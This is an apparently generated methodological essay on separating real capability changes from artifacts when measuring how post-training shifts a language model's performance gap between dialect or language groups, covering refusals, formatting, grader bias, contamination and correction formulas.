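Reporting "no significant change" for group R would suggest that it resembles group Q, although R's data are compatible with a 10-point loss. Leaving R out of the table would hide that nobody knows how post-training affected it. Merging R with similar groups can show whether the merged group changed, but not whether R did.

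The evaluator should also state how many items a conclusive result would require. If R's gap had not changed, about 7,600 items would give an 80% chance of showing that any change was smaller than 3 points. A developer can then decide whether to pay for those items or release the model without knowing its effect on that group.

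## Ruling out causes other than capability

Post-training can change how well a model serves one group relative to another without changing what the model can do. If it makes the model refuse more questions written in one dialect, speakers of that dialect get fewer answers, but the model may be as capable of answering them as before. Other causes, such as a grader that misreads one group's answers, affect only the score. Evaluators need to distinguish these causes because each needs a different fix, and because any of them can hide a real change in capability or create the appearance of one.

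### Answer format

Base models often don't reply in the format a test requires, which pushes their scores towards zero for every group. Suppose a model can answer 60% of group A's questions and 50% of group B's, and post-training changes neither figure. Before post-training, only a tenth of its replies are in the required format, so it scores 6% and 5%. Afterwards, all of them are, so it scores 60% and 50%, and the gap grows from 1 point to 10. Group A also gains more in log-odds (3.16 against 2.94), so checking the result in both percentage points and log-odds doesn't reveal the problem.

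A large share of replies that the scoring program can't read at the earlier checkpoint, on easy items as well as hard ones, suggests that formatting may explain the change in scores. The evaluator can first calculate accuracy among the readable replies alone, which in this example is 60% and 50% at both checkpoints. This check works only if the model follows the format about as often on hard items as on easy ones.

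A better check is to add a few solved examples to the prompt at both checkpoints, so that even a base model can copy the format. *DOVE* (Habba, Arviv and colleagues, 2025) found that such examples make models less sensitive to prompt wording. But *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (2024) cites earlier work in which a strong model scored no better than chance with some templates, even when given examples. If the earlier checkpoint still scores near the floor, the evaluator can't tell how large the gap between groups was before post-training.

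### Refusals and hedging

Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly for both groups before post-training and refuses none. Afterwards it gets 70% of the questions it attempts right for both groups, but refuses 2% of group A's questions and 8% of group B's. If refusals count as wrong answers, the scores are 68.6% and 64.4%, so the gap has grown from zero to 4.2 points. The model now serves group B's users worse than group A's, but fixing this requires changing when it refuses rather than teaching it more.

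To separate refusals from lost capability, the evaluator scores each reply as right, wrong or refused, and compares accuracy on the questions the model attempted. If the model refuses mostly hard questions, this accuracy will look too high for the group that gets more refusals. The evaluator can reduce this bias by using only questions that the model attempted for both groups, both before and after post-training, or by asking the refused questions again with an instruction to give a best answer. The evaluator also needs to decide in advance when a hedged reply counts as an answer.

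*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* found almost no correlation (0.01) between a general tendency to refuse and truthfulness across 134 models, which is a reason to treat refusals separately. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so safety training is a plausible cause when refusals of ordinary questions rise. But these correlations compare different models, so a single stage of post-training could still change both refusals and truthfulness.

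### Reply language and length

Post-training often makes models write longer reasoning, which can push replies past the test's length limit. Suppose the limit is 1,000 tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes), and the same reasoning takes twice as many tokens in group B's language as in English. If typical replies grow from 400 to 700 tokens in English and from 800 to 1,400 in group B's language, the limit will cut off most of group B's replies before the answer. The evaluator can count the replies that reach the limit, then raise the limit and run both checkpoints again.

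A model may also start answering in a language other than the user's. A scoring program that looks for the expected words will then mark correct answers wrong, while a model grader may accept them without flagging the switch. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a review of 33 multilingual papers, recommends pairing model graders with measures that match text against a reference answer, to catch replies in the wrong language variety. It is clearest to record whether the answer is correct, regardless of language, separately from whether it is in the user's language.

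According to the review, model graders can also give longer answers higher scores, and such biases are likely to be worse in languages the grader handles poorly. If replies grew longer for only one group, the evaluator can show the grader only the final answer.

### Leaked test items

The original, standard English version of a public test is often on the web, while the dialect version may be new. If the original questions and answers got into the tuning data, the model can improve on them by memorizing the answers. Suppose a tenth of the original items leaked, and memorization alone raises the model's success rate on those from 70% to 100%. That adds 3 points to the reference group's gain and nothing to the focal group's.

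Leakage of test items into the tuning data shows up as large gains on a few items in one version but little gain on the same items in the other. A developer can search the tuning data for the items, though an exact-wording search will miss paraphrases. An outside evaluator can compare gains on the original items with gains on the reworded standard English versions. If the originals gained much more, memorised wording probably contributed. Equal gains are less conclusive, because a model that has memorised an answer may also give it when the question is reworded. The surest check is to write new items, in both versions, after the developer has finalised the tuning data.

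Person-fit statistics may help detect leaked test items. They measure how improbable a set of answers is, given the test-taker's estimated ability and the items' difficulties. Passing hard items while failing easy ones is improbable, and in human testing it can indicate cheating. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* applies such a statistic to language models, but to detect other kinds of odd behaviour, so how well the statistic detects leaked items is unknown.

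### Prompt templates

A change in the gap between groups may appear with one prompt template and vanish with another. Lin and colleagues found that instructing GPT-4o to reason step by step cut its dialect gap by more than half, so a template can strongly affect the gap at a single checkpoint. The template's effect cancels out of the measured change only if it alters the gap by the same amount before and after post-training.

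Repeating the test with several templates, each used for both groups at both checkpoints, shows how much the result depends on the template. If the true change in the gap between groups varies across templates with a standard deviation of 2 points, a result from one template has 2 points of extra uncertainty. Averaging over five templates reduces this to 0.9 points.

PrismEval, a method from the dissertation *Measurement Non-invariance in Complex Psychometric Systems*, treats each combination of prompt settings as a group, much as a test for people treats native and non-native speakers as groups. A person's group doesn't change during the test, but changing a prompt can affect both the items and the test-taker. For example, moving the right option to the end of the list may make certain items harder for every model, while asking for an unfamiliar answer format may make one model worse at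 every item.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model X | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| Model Y | −1.0 | 0 |

Item 1 became harder relative to item 2 by 1.0 for both models, which is a change in relative difficulty. Model X lost 0.5 more than model Y on both items, which is a change in relative ability. An equal loss for both models on both items could be a change in either difficulty or ability, because response data can't fix the zero point of an ability scale.

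PrismEval estimates the average effect of each prompt setting, then allows individual items to differ from what those averages predict. The dissertation applied it to five open-weight models and 6,005 combinations of settings from *DOVE*, a collection of more than 250 million prompt variations and model outputs. Scores depended strongly on the prompt, and some models were consistently more sensitive than others. This is strong evidence about these five models but limited evidence about models in general, and the study compared prompts rather than users. If post-training changes how sensitive a model is to prompts, and one group's wording resembles a prompt the model handles badly, the gap between groups of users could change.

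### A grader that misreads one group

Suppose true accuracy rises from 50% to 70% for both groups. The grader never accepts a wrong answer, but it accepts 98% of correct answers in group A's version and only 90% in group B's.

| | True accuracy, both groups | Measured, group A | Measured, group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 50% | 49.0% | 45.0% |
| After | 70% | 68.6% | 63.0% |
| Gain | 20 points | 19.6 points | 18.0 points |

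The measured gap changes by 1.6 points, even though the groups gained equally and the grader was no stricter after post-training than before. The grader's error doesn't cancel because it multiplies each score instead of shifting it by a fixed amount.

measured gain = true gain × (acceptance rate + rejection rate − 1)

The acceptance rate is the share of correct answers that the grader accepts, and the rejection rate is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. The multiplier is 0.98 for group A and 0.90 for group B. If the grader also accepted 5% of group B's wrong answers, that group's multiplier would fall to 0.85 and its measured gain to 17 points. The false change in the gap also grows with the true gain from post-training.

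To correct an LLM judge's scores for a group, the evaluator has people who know the group's language or dialect score a sample of the same replies. The evaluator then uses the sample to estimate how often the judge marks right replies wrong and wrong replies right. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends correcting the scores with a formula that uses these two rates and that epidemiologists have long used for imperfect medical tests.

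corrected accuracy = (measured accuracy + rejection rate − 1) / (acceptance rate + rejection rate − 1)

Dividing group B's scores by 0.90 gives 0.45/0.90 = 50% before post-training and 0.63/0.90 = 70% after it. Group A's scores also return to 50% and 70%, so the false change in the gap disappears.

The human-scored sample leaves some uncertainty about the rates. Lee and colleagues give a formula for the variance of a corrected score, where n is the number of replies the grader scored, and c and w are the numbers of correct and wrong replies in that sample.

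variance = [measured × (1 − measured)/n + (1 − corrected)² × rejection × (1 − rejection)/w + corrected² × acceptance × (1 − acceptance)/c] / (acceptance + rejection − 1)²

Suppose people score 500 correct replies for each group at each checkpoint, and the rejection rate is known to be 100%. If the acceptance rate is estimated separately for each of the four sets of replies, sampling error in those estimates alone gives the corrected change in the gap a standard error of 1.4 points, almost as large as the bias the correction removes.

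The evaluator can assume that the grader treats a group's replies the same way at both checkpoints and estimate one rate per group from 1,000 replies, which lowers the standard error to 0.2 points. An error in this shared rate changes both of the group's scores in the same proportion, so most of it cancels when the scores are subtracted to find the gain. But post-training often changes how replies are written. If the grader accepted 90% of group B's correct answers before post-training and 92% after it, using the average rate of 91% would overstate the group's gain by 1.3 points.

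*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that correcting two models' scores with the same grader error rates can make a comparison less accurate. On a set of biology questions, a Gemma model was truly 4.8 points more accurate than a Qwen model, but raw grades from Mistral Large put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with the same error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 points behind. Using separate error rates for each model gave an interval that included the true difference, but it ran from 64 points behind to 53 ahead. The interval was so wide because the correction divides by the grader's multiplier, which was only 0.09 for Gemma, and dividing by such a small number magnifies every error.

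Fiedler advises reporting the multiplier for each model, and the difference between them, with confidence intervals. In a study of user groups, that means reporting one multiplier for each group at each checkpoint. A small difference doesn't prove that a shared correction is safe. On mathematics questions, the interval for the difference included zero, yet the shared correction made Gemma appear 8.9 points behind when the models were almost level.

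A method called PPI++ did better in both subjects. It starts from the human scores and uses the grader only to adjust them.

estimate = average human score + weight × (grader's average on the whole test − grader's average on the human-scored sample)

The weight shrinks as the grader gets worse, so with a useless grader the estimate relies only on the human scores. On the biology questions, PPI++ correctly showed Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at 14.9 points, about three times the true value. When the multiplier is close to zero, the best fix is a better grader.

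### Evidence of grader bias by language and dialect

Acceptance rates of 98% and 90% are not extreme. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Fu and Liu, 2025) had five models grade correct reference answers in a total of 25 languages. GPT-4o accepted 92% of the answers on a reading test and 85% on a mathematics test. The study included no wrong answers, so it can't show how often graders accept those.

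Its main result is an average agreement between languages of about 0.3, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. This makes graders look less consistent than they are, because the measure can be low even when almost every verdict is the same. GPT-3.5 accepted 98% of the reading answers, so its verdicts in any two languages could differ on at most about 5% of answers on average, yet its agreement score was 0.14.

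The direction of the bias is hard to predict. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) reports that graders' scores for identical content differed by 0.4 to 0.5 points between languages on a five-point scale, with Hindi and Hebrew near the top and French, Italian and Spanish near the bottom. In *Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), graders chose between two answers. They were most accurate in European languages and least accurate in African ones, and when the question was in English, they usually favoured an English answer over one in another language. In *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026), graders agreed with human experts less in English than in the other languages tested. A fixed bonus for one language would cancel out when calculating that group's gain from post-training, but a difference in accuracy would not.

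Most evidence about how graders treat dialects comes from reward models, such as the 4-point drop in accuracy that Mire and colleagues found for African American English. Grader bias may be smaller when a model replies to dialect speakers in standard English, since Zhou, Luo and colleagues found that the language of the answer usually affected graders more than the language of the question. Grader bias also can't explain every dialect gap, because *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) found lower accuracy in several dialects on multiple-choice questions, which a program can score without a model.

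Few studies check their graders in the languages where the risk of error is greatest. Of the 33 papers in the 2026 review, eight did not compare the grader with human or reference scores, and some others made the comparison only in English. A simple partial check is to grade each reply twice, once in the original language and once in English translation. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) did this and found close agreement for most languages but slightly different results for Zulu. The check is only partial because the translation could cause a disagreement, and the two grades could agree because the grader made the same mistake twice.

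### Item response methods for graders

A grader may be fair on most items but misread one group's answers to a few. The R package aiDIF, documented in *Package {aiDIF}* (Hait, 2026), compares human and model scores to find such items. *Introduction to aiDIF* distinguishes differential item functioning (DIF) under human scoring, DIF under model scoring, and the difference between the two, which it calls differential AI scoring bias.

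scoring bias = (model − human, focal group) − (model − human, reference group)

Each term is an item's easiness in log-odds. If switching from human to model scoring lowers an item's easiness by 0.6 for the focal group and 0.1 for the reference group, the scoring bias is −0.5. An item that is equally unfair under both kinds of scoring has a scoring bias of zero, because the difference between groups is the same in the human and model scores.

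The package's paired design assumes that humans and the model scored exactly the same responses. Their errors are then correlated, so the package estimates the correlation by refitting both sets of scores on resampled test-takers. It also assumes that the two groups contain different test-takers, which is true of a trial with human users but false when the same language models answer both group versions. In that case, the standard errors will probably be too large, although similarities among related models have the opposite effect.

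Like other DIF methods, aiDIF needs a zero point. Its "linked" option assumes that the grader treats the groups alike on most items, so it can't detect a bias that shifts every item equally. The grader in the worked example rejects 10% of correct answers, which lowers an item's log-odds of being marked correct by 0.20 if its true success rate is 50%, but by 0.75 if the rate is 90%. The package might therefore flag the easiest items even though the grader was equally strict on every item.

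*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) tests whether graders measure anything consistently. Its item response model treats the replies as test-takers and different wordings of the grading instructions as items.

P(score of at least k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−discrimination × (quality − threshold for k)))

One study modeled quality as a property of the reply and gave each wording of the grading instructions its own discrimination (how sharply it separates better replies from worse ones) and thresholds (how good a reply must be to get each score). It added typing errors, line breaks or synonyms to the instructions and checked whether the measurements stayed stable. It also estimated how much of the variation in quality scores reflected real differences between replies, and required at least 70%. None of the seven graders met both standards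 on every criterion. More detailed instructions and a request for step-by-step reasoning often made graders more stable. For example, one measure of GPT-4o's instability in judging how natural a reply sounded fell from 0.28 to 0.01.

The researchers then compared the graders' quality estimates with human scores. On one summary-writing criterion, all the estimates rose with the human scores, though at different rates. On one image criterion, some graders' estimates stayed level or fell, which suggests that they were measuring something other than what people scored. The study didn't compare user groups, and a stable grader can still be unfair, for example by rejecting the same correct answers from group B every time. To test for this bias, an evaluator could use the human scores as a common standard and let the thresholds differ by group.

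### The order of the checks

The evaluator should commit to these checks before seeing how the gap changed. Checking only unwelcome results would remove false gaps but miss cases where the gains only appear equal. Several causes can act at once, so the evaluator should continue after finding one. The checks below are roughly in order of increasing effort, and the evaluator recalculates the change in the gap after each.

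1. Count unreadable replies, refusals, replies cut off by the length limit and replies in the wrong language, for each group at each checkpoint. The saved records already contain everything needed.
2. Search the tuning data for the test items, if the developer allows it, and compare gains on original and reworded items.
3. Grade the saved replies again, using only the final answers, then English translations, then a second grader.
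4. Run both checkpoints again with solved examples, a higher length limit and several templates.
5. Have people score a sample of replies from each group at each checkpoint, and correct the grader's scores.
6. Write new items in both versions, have native speakers check them, and repeat the test.
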